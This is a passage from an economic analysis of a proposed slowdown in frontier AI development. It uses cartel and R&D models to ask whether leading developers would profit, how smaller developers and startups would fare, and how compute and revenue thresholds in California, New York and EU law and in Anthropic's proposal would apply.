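| Firms in the group | Joint earnings when they compete | Joint earnings when they act as one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 144 | −56 |
| 3 | 300 | 225 | −75 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 900 | +400 |

Four of the five firms, or 80 percent, have to join for the group to break even. Salant and colleagues show that 80 percent is the lowest break-even share for any number of firms in a market of this kind. With 12 equal firms, 10 have to join before the group gains, and with 100 firms, 92 have to join. Up to a point, a larger group also loses more than a smaller one, as the first two rows show.

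The outsiders together gain 250, while the three leaders together lose 75, so each leader would rather be an outsider. If one leader left the agreement and the other two continued to act as one firm, the one that left would earn 144 instead of the 75 it earns under the agreement. This gives leaders a reason to prefer a law that binds all of them over a voluntary agreement that any of them can leave.

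Salant and colleagues acknowledge the objection that firms sophisticated enough to merge would hardly be naive enough to ignore how their rivals will respond. But in the five-firm market, leaders who foresaw the response would not cut their output at all. If they withdrew one unit, the margin would rise by only a third of a unit once the outsiders had adjusted. The leaders would lose 10 on the unit they withdrew and gain about 9.7 on the other 29, leaving them slightly worse off, and larger cuts would reduce their profit further.

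If firms outside the slowdown can expand this freely, the leaders would need a reason other than higher margins to hold back, such as concern about safety, and Gomez's word "cartel" fits them poorly. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Joining a slowdown under these conditions would be another such sacrifice.

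Holding back might also save the leaders money, though. A leader that earns 75 instead of 100 still gains if it saves more than 25 in fixed costs, perhaps by canceling a training run. After the newcomer arrives, the leader would have to save about 44. Salant and colleagues make a similar point about mergers, which can be profitable if the merged company saves enough by closing a plant.

The 80 percent figure also depends on the assumptions that all firms are equal, that each additional unit costs the same to produce, and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The threshold can be lower with other patterns of demand, although under fairly general conditions a group still needs at least half the market. Equality is the least realistic of these assumptions for AI, where a few leaders could be a small fraction of all developers and still make most of the sales.

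### How much outsiders can expand

Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, describe a model that suits unequal firms better. One large seller, the dominant firm, faces many small ones. The small firms treat the market price as given and supply more when it rises, and the dominant firm sells to whatever demand they leave. A group of leaders that set its price jointly would be in the same position as a dominant firm. Its most profitable margin, as a fraction of the price, would be:

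margin ÷ price = S ÷ (D + (1 − S) × R)

S is the group's share of sales. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers reduce their total purchases by D percent and outsiders increase their supply by R percent, so R measures outsiders' ability to expand.

Suppose customers buy 100 units, 60 from the leaders and 40 from outsiders, and that D is 2 and R is 5. If the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy 2 fewer units and outsiders supply 2 more (5 percent of 40). The leaders therefore lose 4 of their 60 units, or about 6.7 percent. They earn 1 percent more on each unit they still sell but lose the margin on the units they no longer sell. The gain and the loss balance when the margin is 15 percent of the price, because 15 percent of 6.7 percent is 1 percent. The formula gives the same answer, 0.6 ÷ (2 + 0.4 × 5) = 0.15.

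If the leaders' share stays at 60 percent and D stays at 2, their margin depends on R as follows:

| Outsiders' extra supply when the price rises 1 percent (R) | Leaders' margin as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 30 percent |
| 1 percent | 25 percent |
| 5 percent | 15 percent |
| 20 percent | 6 percent |

The table probably understates the effect of outsiders' ability to expand, because outsiders that can expand easily would also take some of the leaders' 60 percent share, which would lower the leaders' margin further.

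Kaplow and Shapiro count entry by new firms as part of R, since an extra unit has the same effect on the price whether an old firm or a new one supplies it. In the extreme case, newcomers would supply any amount at a certain price, and the leaders could not charge more than that, however large their market share. Open-weight models may come close to this extreme for simple tasks.

Much of the dispute between critics and defenders of a slowdown is effectively about R. Either compliance costs or a shortage of chips could keep R low.

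### When outsiders cannot expand

Now suppose the two outsiders in the five-firm market can't sell more than 10 units each, perhaps because they can't get more computing power, and no new firm can enter. The three leaders again halve their output to 5. Total output falls to 35, and this time it stays there. The margin is 25, and each leader earns 5 × 25 = 125, more than it earned before the slowdown.

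| | Total output | Margin | Each leader earns | Each outsider earns | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 50 | 10 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Two outsiders expand freely | 45 | 15 | 75 | 225 | 67% |
| A third outsider enters | 48.75 | 11.25 | 56 | 127 | 92% |
| Two outsiders cannot expand | 35 | 25 | 125 | 250 | 0% |

The same restraint lowers each leader's profit by 25 when outsiders can expand and raises it by 25 when they can't. In the second case, cutting output by a third instead of a half would raise each leader's profit further, to about 133. Leaders who cared only about profit would in that case want some restraint, as the critics suspect.

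The outsiders also earn more when they can't expand, 250 each instead of 225. When both are free to expand, each takes customers without regard to how this lowers the other's margin. The limit on their output prevents this, much as an agreement between them would. Under the limit, their combined market share rises from 40 percent to 57 percent, although neither sells more than before. The higher profits come from customers, who buy 30 percent less than before the slowdown, at a margin two and a half times as high.

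In practice, outsiders could probably expand somewhat. A leader that sells half as much needs the margin to double, from 10 to 20, to earn what it did before. The margin reaches 20 if the outsiders replace 5 of the 15 missing units, each expanding by a quarter, to 12.5. So the leaders profit from halving their output if leakage is below one third, and lose if it is above.

A shortage of computing power might not set a fixed limit on smaller developers, since they could perhaps get more chips by paying more. Salant and colleagues note that if each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, firms outside the group respond less to its restraint, which makes that restraint more profitable. Outsiders' rising costs can therefore help the leaders even when no one prevents the outsiders from growing.

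Amodei's remark about chips matters because if the frontier companies' computing power keeps others from expanding, pacing could enrich those companies even with a generous exemption for everyone else. To benefit as he predicts, challengers need chips, money and engineers as well as an exemption.

### Where the model misfits AI

The five-firm market represents slower improvement as a cut in output, but in a real slowdown the leaders could keep selling as much as they liked. At first, smaller firms would have no unmet demand to fill. They would gain only as their own models improved relative to the leaders'.

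An accounting firm might pay 100 a month for a leading developer's model that is worth 160 a month to it, a net gain of 60. A smaller developer's model costs 40 and is worth 90, a net gain of 50, so the firm stays with the leader. In a normal year, both models become worth 30 more, and the leader's advantage stays at 10. But if the leader's model improves by only 10 during a slowdown while the smaller developer's improves by 30, the firm would gain 70 from the leader's model and 80 from the smaller developer's, which gives it a reason to switch.

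The leader could keep this customer by cutting its price by a little more than 10. So the margin may fall in a slowdown, whereas it rises in the five-firm market. The smaller developer might then gain neither the customer nor a higher price, and the accounting firm would get most of the benefit. Higher prices are likely only if the leaders also stop competing on price, or if chips are so scarce that no one can serve more customers.

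Kaplow and Shapiro accept higher prices as a loose proxy for other harms to customers, including slower innovation. In that sense, a customer pays more if a slowdown leaves it with a worse model at the same price. But smaller firms can't make up for missing quality by selling more units. If a drug company needs a model better than any that exists, more copies of a weaker model may be no use to it. For such a customer, leakage stays at zero until an outsider builds a model as good as the one the slowdown delayed.

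It could then rise suddenly. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leaders, and the leaders slow to half their normal pace while the follower keeps its own. During the first year, the follower replaces none of the progress the leaders have given up, because its models are still worse than theirs. After 12 months, the leaders have made six months' worth of progress and the follower has made 12, so they are level. If the follower continued at full speed, it would then begin to replace the missing progress. This example assumes that a smaller developer could keep up its normal pace for that long.

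The case in which outsiders can't expand also applies only partly to AI. The leaders in that case earned 125 each because their smaller output made the product scarce. Slower improvement doesn't make existing models scarcer, so leading AI developers would have to profit in other ways, such as by saving on training or keeping customers who would otherwise move to a rival's better model.

Finally, the outsiders in the five-firm market face no limits and grow to three times the size of the leaders. But under Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, a smaller developer would be free of limits only until its models were among the very best, so it would have much less chance of overtaking the leaders.

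## The case that competition would move to products, prices and customers

In the accounting-firm example, the leader could keep its customer by cutting its price when its model no longer improved as fast as its rival's. Some commentators expect that if a slowdown stops companies across the industry from competing on model capability, they will compete harder on price, service and the products they build around their models. This would affect smaller developers and application startups differently, because the developers sell models and the startups buy them.

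Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes the call for pacing comes from sincere concern about safety, but that pacing would also solve business problems for the leaders. One is the "capability overhang", the gap between what models can already do and what customers use them for. Slower progress would give the companies time to close it.

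Some investors expect a similar shift even without a slowdown. The venture capital firm Mayfield argues in *The AI Business Model Era* that as models converge in performance, companies will set themselves apart by reliability, speed, cost and how easy their models are for developers to use.

### Agreeing on one thing and competing on the rest

Economists use the term semicollusion for markets in which firms cooperate on one decision and compete on others. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2010), a survey of the research, describes a legal cartel that German coal producers formed in 1919. The members agreed on total production, which held up the price, and divided that production in proportion to each mine's capacity. Every member therefore expanded its capacity to win a larger share. Eventually the industry could produce about 25 percent more than it had ever sold in a boom.

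The cartel's high price made each additional sale more profitable, so the members were willing to spend more to win it. In some models, firms spend so much competing for sales that they earn less than if they had never agreed on a price.

But a mutual slowdown would restrain research, and Steen and Sørgard find that, in theory, agreements to restrain research don't generally cause tougher competition elsewhere and may even help firms to collude on prices. Restricting an expensive form of competition can simply save firms money. When the United States banned television advertising for tobacco in 1970, the tobacco companies' profits apparently rose, because the ban spared them expensive competition for market share. Leading AI developers might likewise be glad to stop competing through expensive training runs, and see no reason to compete harder in other ways.

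### A model of coordinated research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, examine two firms that coordinate their research but compete in sales. Each firm first chooses how much research to do. A unit of research lowers the firm's own production cost by 1 for every unit it sells. It also lowers the rival's cost by a fraction s, the spillover, because some of the knowledge leaks out. The firms then choose their output separately, as in the five-firm market. The arithmetic would be the same if research made each unit worth 1 more to customers, which is closer to what happens in AI.

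If the firms choose their research separately, each does this much:

research = D × (2 − s) ÷ [4.5 × b × g − (2 − s) × (1 + s)]

If they choose it together to maximize their combined profit, each does this much:

research = D × (1 + s) ÷ [4.5 × b × g − (1 + s)²]

D is the initial difference between the most any customer would pay and the cost of producing a unit. The price falls by b for each additional unit sold, and x units of research cost g × x² ÷ 2.

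Suppose D is 60, b is 1, g is 2 and a fifth of the benefit spills over, so s is 0.2. Firms that choose separately each do 108 ÷ 6.84, or about 15.8 units of research. Firms that coordinate each do 72 ÷ 7.56, or about 9.5 units, 40 percent less.

Coordination reduces research whenever the spillover, s, is below one half. One firm's research lowers its rival's costs but also takes away some of its customers, and below one half the lost customers hurt the rival more than the lower costs help. In the example, each extra unit of research by one firm reduces the other's sales by 0.2 units. Firms that coordinate take this harm into account, which a firm choosing alone does not. With a spillover of 0.8, research would help the rival on balance, and coordination would raise research from about 10.5 to 18.8 units per firm.

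A slowdown adopted for safety would limit research whatever the spillover. But the spillover affects whether the leaders would profit from the limit. At 0.8, any cut below 10.5 units would make both firms poorer. At 0.2, a moderate cut makes both richer:

| | Separate research | Coordinated research | No research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 15.8 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Total output | 52.6 | 47.6 | 40 |
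| Margin per unit | 26.3 | 23.8 | 20 |
| Each firm's earnings from sales | 692.5 | 566.9 | 400 |
| Each firm's research cost | 249.3 | 90.7 | 0 |
| Each firm's profit | 443.2 | 476.2 | 400 |

Coordination lowers each firm's earnings from sales by about 126 but saves it about 159 in research costs. The two firms would gain from any joint limit between about 3.3 and 15.8 units. A complete halt would cost them more in lost sales than it saved.

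This result gives little support to the idea that competition would move elsewhere. The firms still compete in sales, but they sell less than before. Their margin falls because the price rises by only 5, while their costs are 7.5 higher than they would have been with more research. An extra customer is therefore worth slightly less to each firm, whereas in the coal cartel it was worth more. If leading developers compete harder on price or products during a slowdown, it must be for some other reason.

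### Chips that move from training to customers

One possible reason is the shortage of chips, which the model leaves out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how computing power went from plentiful to scarce. A halt in training would free many of the leaders' chips to serve customers.

In the five-firm market, suppose a chip shortage holds each firm to 8 units instead of the 10 it would like to sell. Total output is 40, the margin is 20 and each firm earns 160 before fixed costs. Now the three leaders stop training and use the freed chips to serve customers, while the two smaller firms still can't sell more than 8 units each. Each leader expands to 11 units, which raises total output to 49 and lowers the margin to 11.

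Each smaller firm's earnings drop from 160 to 88, even though no rule restrains it and its costs haven't changed. Customers, including application startups, buy more at a lower price. The opposite happened when the leaders cut their output and smaller firms prospered. A training halt could help or hurt smaller developers, depending on whether they gain more from the leaders' slower improvement than they lose from lower prices for the leaders' existing models.

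The leading developers compete on price. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, describes a price war in September. OpenAI introduced two models that cost its top business customers half as much as the previous versions, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on price and performance, but within a day the new releases removed much of its price advantage.

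However, these price cuts came with new models. DeepSeek, for example, could charge less for its new model because of technical improvements. A slowdown that also covered research into efficiency would remove this source of lower prices, and any further cuts would have to come out of profit margins. If the slowdown covered only the most capable models, the leaders could keep developing cheaper ones and might assign more of their researchers to them.

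This would hurt a smaller developer whose main advantage is its low price. The smaller developer in the accounting-firm example charged 40 when the leader charged 100, and it might win few customers if the leader offered a similar model for 45. Open-weight models also put pressure on its price. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price. In October, Meta released a frontier model to sell and, three days later, published the weights of another that runs on two desktop computers. Patience thinks the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for the paid one. It could be good enough for many of Mistral's customers too.

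### What application startups would gain and lose

Slower progress would give an application startup more time before a new model makes its product redundant. Suppose a product costs $4 million to build and earns $500,000 a month until a general model can do the same job. If that model arrives after six months, the product earns $3 million and loses money. If a slowdown delays the model to nine months, it earns $4.5 million and makes a profit. Some products that aren't worth building at the normal pace of progress would therefore become worthwhile.

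But a startup may be waiting for a better model. If an automated tax adviser makes too many mistakes to sell, its developer may be counting on the next model to fix them. Suppose the developer spends $500,000 a month, has $2 million left and expects that model in three months. If the model is delayed by another three months, the developer will run out of money two months before it arrives. A delay can therefore rescue a startup whose product makes up for a model's weaknesses, but ruin one whose product depends on the model's strengths. Some startups that buy from the leaders are already uneasy, as Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

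Leaders could also enter the startups' markets, as they have already done while developing models at full speed. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then expanded the tool just before release until it competed with their products. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer left Figma's board. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, overtook two established rivals in revenue, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which is also an Anthropic customer. OpenAI sells a programming tool too, and Stratechery noted in May that OpenAI was forming a company to help customers use AI and that other developers were close to doing the same.

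These examples show that leading developers don't need a slowdown to compete with their customers. A slowdown would add to the pressure mainly if it freed engineers or chips from training that product teams were short of. A specialist in training large models may not be much help with a design tool, but a company whose AI writes most of its code can probably move people between projects more easily than companies once could.

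Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor in July that companies have to use the leaders' products to stay competitive, even though this means sending their intellectual property to "somebody who might be trying to replace you". He added that he was not scared of Anthropic. Quinn Slack, chief executive of the programming startup Amp, said rivalry among suppliers matters because if only one company wins the race to build models, it can "push around and stomp their customers".

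Price competition between model suppliers helps startups, but it also gives the suppliers a stronger reason to enter the startups' markets. Suppose a startup charges a customer 100 a month, pays a leader 40 for use of its model and spends 30 on everything else, so it keeps 30. The leader spends 15 running the model and keeps 25. If the leader won the customer with a similar product at the same price and with the same other costs, it would earn 55, which is 30 more. If competition lowers the model's price to 20, the startup keeps 50, but the leader earns only 5 from supplying the model and would earn 50 more by taking the customer.

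Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* makes this argument about the whole industry. If several companies have equally good models, selling access to them becomes less profitable, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the computing power. A slowdown in which more developers caught up with the leaders could therefore push the leaders toward the startups' markets.

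Startups can protect themselves by using models from more than one supplier. Thompson argued earlier in the year that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from combining a model with its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. He has since become less sure. He built a harness himself, though with difficulty, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft uses one harness with many models, including open-weight ones. A startup with a harness like that can switch models when its supplier raises prices or becomes a competitor. Slower releases would give startups more time to make their products work with several models.

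### When only release slows

If the leaders agreed to limit only the release of stronger models, they might still use those models themselves or give them to chosen partners, so startups would lack access that some of their rivals had.

In April, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A security startup outside the program had to compete without the model against any rival that had it. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The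 exclusive access had lasted about two months, which was too short for most companies to build a lasting lead. If a restriction lasted longer, whether a company had access could matter more than the quality of its product.

A general release can also give some customers a weaker model than others. The Decoder reports that Anthropic quietly reduced Fable 5's performance for customers who were using it to build their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, the company agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. The official purpose was to stop foreign adversaries and rival developers from using the model to improve their own technology, but some startups suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep the best technology for its own products. The investor Martin Casado, who has a stake in the dispute as a board member of Cursor, had predicted in April that eventually only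 the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them.

In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal would also leave competition unfair, because a leader could use an internal model to design and write a product that runs on a public model, then sell that product without releasing the internal one. A startup with access only to the public model might need more engineers and more time to produce the same thing.

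Big Technology says Anthropic and OpenAI have a narrow lead, and suggests that companies in that position may do best to "pull up the ladder" and keep their strongest models for their own products. It acknowledges that this would probably destroy much of their revenue from selling access. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

Developers normally have a strong reason to release a model, because they lose revenue by holding it back. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centers to serve about a hundred approved companies. But a binding limit on release would take away this revenue whether or not the leaders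 used the model internally. They would then give up nothing by using it internally, and would still have every reason to recover its cost that way.

Smaller developers may gain from such a limit even as application startups lose, because restricted access gives customers a reason to want a model that no supplier can withdraw. In *AI Value Chain*, Shisa.AI, a small developer of open Japanese-language models, cites controlled releases as one reason it emphasizes customers' control over their own models and data.

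### When leaders would keep the savings

Leaders could also keep what they save on research and compete no harder than before. In the example with scarce chips, the three leaders would each earn 160 if they all left the freed chips idle, compared with 121 if they all used them to expand, and they would save the cost of training either way. But a leader that expanded to 14 units while the others stayed at 8 would earn 196, so each would have an incentive to expand.

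An agreement on research could help leading developers resist undercutting each other on price. Steen and Sørgard describe a model in which a firm that undercuts the others also ends the research agreement. It then faces a price war and a return to expensive research, so it has more to lose by cutting its price. This deterrent is more likely to work if firms are similar in size and can see each other's prices. Leading developers publish many of their prices, although large customers can negotiate private discounts.

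The evidence from other industries is thin. One study in the survey found that US companies became less likely to join research ventures after the government made price fixing riskier by offering leniency to cartel members who confessed. This suggests that some ventures had been helping companies to collude, but Steen and Sørgard caution that other changes could explain the decline.

Leaders are less able to keep the savings if other firms offer a close substitute. Big Technology expects that if one or two companies had a long lead, they would sell their models at a high markup and "bank the margins", while several companies with equal models would have to compete on products. If there is no close substitute, a slowdown could prolong the profitable months that Ball describes, because no rival leader would end them by releasing a better model.

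If a slowdown kept leading developers from growing through better models, those whose valuations depend on growth would have to find other ways to grow, and investors might not accept higher profits on stagnant sales for long. But a leader would hardly reorganize its staff or start a price war during a delay of a few weeks.

The effect could differ by task. A startup that sells document summaries, which many models can write, would probably pay less for its models. A startup that sells complex engineering work might pay the same high price and wait longer for an improvement if only the leaders' models can do that work.

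## Whether the rules would bind smaller firms

A slowdown would affect a smaller developer very differently depending on whether it had to slow down too. Amodei says the rules would exempt smaller developers, while Sacks expects them to eliminate startups.

No law yet requires developers to slow down, but California, New York and the European Union have safety laws for the most capable models. A slowdown law would probably use the same method to decide which developers to regulate. All three jurisdictions start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and New York and 10^25 in the EU.

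Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, while a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. Most startups can't afford either, but a well-funded one could afford the smaller run.

### Who the current rules cover

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must publish a short report on it, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only developers with revenue over $500 million a year must also publish and follow a safety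 framework, assess catastrophic risks and disclose summaries of the results. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company counts as large.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the state adopted California's thresholds. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

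New York's rules still differ from California's. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must pay a share of the New York regulator's operating costs. If the regulator cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.002 percent for one earning $50 billion. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would make the percentage the same for every developer.

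The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so it can cover a developer that California's law does not. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put it above the threshold.

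Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal from June, combines both kinds of test. It would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million. The higher revenue threshold favors smaller firms, but the newer proposal also imposes heavier duties.

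| | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | All: short report on each model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: safety framework, risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also register and help fund the regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
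| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, plus any the Commission designates | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | Risk reports every six months, independent evaluation, security program | Fines that scale with revenue; an agency could block releases |
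| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, internal checking team, external auditor, board committee | None |

The same developer can be exempt under one rule and fully regulated under another. Here are four imaginary developers, the first two of which spend less than $1 billion a year on research:

| Developer | California and New York | EU | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
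| $200 million revenue, model of 3 × 10^25 operations | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt |
| $200 million revenue, model of 2 × 10^26 operations | Light duties | Full duties | Exempt |
| No revenue, $1.5 billion on research, model of 2 × 10^26 operations | Light duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| $2 billion AI revenue, model of 3 × 10^25 operations | Exempt | Full duties | Full duties |

As Amodei says, Anthropic's proposal would not apply to most smaller developers. The exception is a newcomer with rich investors and nothing to sell yet. Such a company may be the most likely to challenge the leaders, and it would have to meet the same requirements as they do.

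The rules are less likely to bind application startups. DWT says that companies that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for a particular purpose) probably isn't one in California either, because the law counts the computing power the developer itself has used. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few startups could afford for a large model.

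### The six companies in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, has no threshold. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to the four layers of oversight in the table and to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

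Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies set deadlines in December. Each is to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

No smaller developer signed, so none has to adopt these measures. The added burden on the signatories is also modest, since they had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. But the accord could still reach other firms through legislation or customer demands. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, though a law would need a threshold that the accord doesn't supply. Large customers might also start to expect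 an external audit from every supplier. The startup AIUC released a private standard for such audits last year, with input from more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies, which are the kind of customers that could insist on it.

In September, Bores and other state legislators called on "all frontier AI laboratories" to negotiate a pacing framework, but they didn't define "frontier." If the laboratories decided for themselves who belonged, a smaller developer might come under pressure to join an agreement it had no part in writing.

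### How a threshold can discourage growth

A revenue threshold exempts small firms, but it also gives a growing firm a reason to stay below it. Suppose that crossing California's $500 million threshold adds $5 million a year to a developer's compliance costs, and that the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need $25 million in extra revenue to cover those costs, so a developer that could bring in $510 million would make more profit by stopping at $500 million.

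Firms do respond to regulatory thresholds. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied companies and their patents in France, where many labor regulations begin to apply at 50 employees. They found that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold. These companies also respond less to growth in demand for their products, apparently because they don't want to expand past 50. From a model fitted to these data, the economists estimate that the regulations reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5 percent. The loss consists of incremental improvements, because a small gain wasn't worth crossing the threshold for. Companies that innovated despite the regulations tended to aim for something more radical.

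This probably matters little for a revenue threshold in AI. A developer whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks, whereas a French company may spend years near 50 employees. AI developers are also more like the radical innovators, because they are usually trying for a very large gain.

A slowdown would give developers a stronger incentive to stay below a computing threshold. If a new model would earn a developer $50 million a month, a three-month wait would cost it $150 million, thirty times as much as the duties in the example. A developer near the threshold might therefore keep its next model just below it, and the leaders would face one fewer serious challenger. The harm would be smaller if crossing the threshold cost little at first and only models well beyond it faced longer waits.

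### How a computing threshold becomes outdated

Jared Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 requires a published report on each new model above that threshold. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one such model, but the law would not require it to report on the smaller models.

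A slowdown law with the same threshold could restrain followers instead of leaders. A leader could go on releasing very efficient models trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, while the law would restrict a less skilled follower that needed 2 × 10^26 operations to build a weaker model.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help only temporarily. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train will take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later.

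A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many firms. As chips get cheaper, a run of 10^25 operations may cost $5 million instead of $14 million, and a rule meant for a handful of companies would then apply to dozens. A revenue test guards against this, which is one advantage of Anthropic's combined test over the EU's.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least annually and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would stop efficient models from falling outside the rules, but it would also cover a small developer, however few people it employed, as soon as it built a model as capable as the leaders'. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may come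 to pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

### What compliance would cost

A duty that costs every developer the same amount burdens the smallest most. At $5 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue from a firm earning $50 million, 1 percent from one earning $500 million and 0.01 percent from one earning $50 billion. The same $5 million is less than 4 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run but more than a third of the cost of a $14 million run. Because the EU's rules have the lower threshold and no revenue test, they could burden a small developer the most.

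Nobody has published good figures for what frontier developers spend on compliance, but there are estimates for parts of it. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used leading AI models to estimate the work required by an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between about $214,000 and $562,000. These are guesses about a version of the law that New York has since changed, but they suggest that the cost of writing documents would not ruin a developer.

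Automated testing can be cheap too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models through nine sets of tests, 21,730 attempts in all, for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. It costs more to build an organization that can handle compliance. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The estimate covers high-risk applications, such as hiring software, not frontier models.

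Staff would cost more than computing. Ten specialists at $400,000 a year each, plus $1 million for computing, would cost $5 million. Anthropic's proposal would require an independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and regular attempts to break into the developer's systems. Anthropic concedes that a mature market for independent evaluation does not yet exist. While evaluators are scarce, the leading developers can outbid smaller ones. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common industry fund, which would spare smaller developers some of the cost if contributions rose with revenue.

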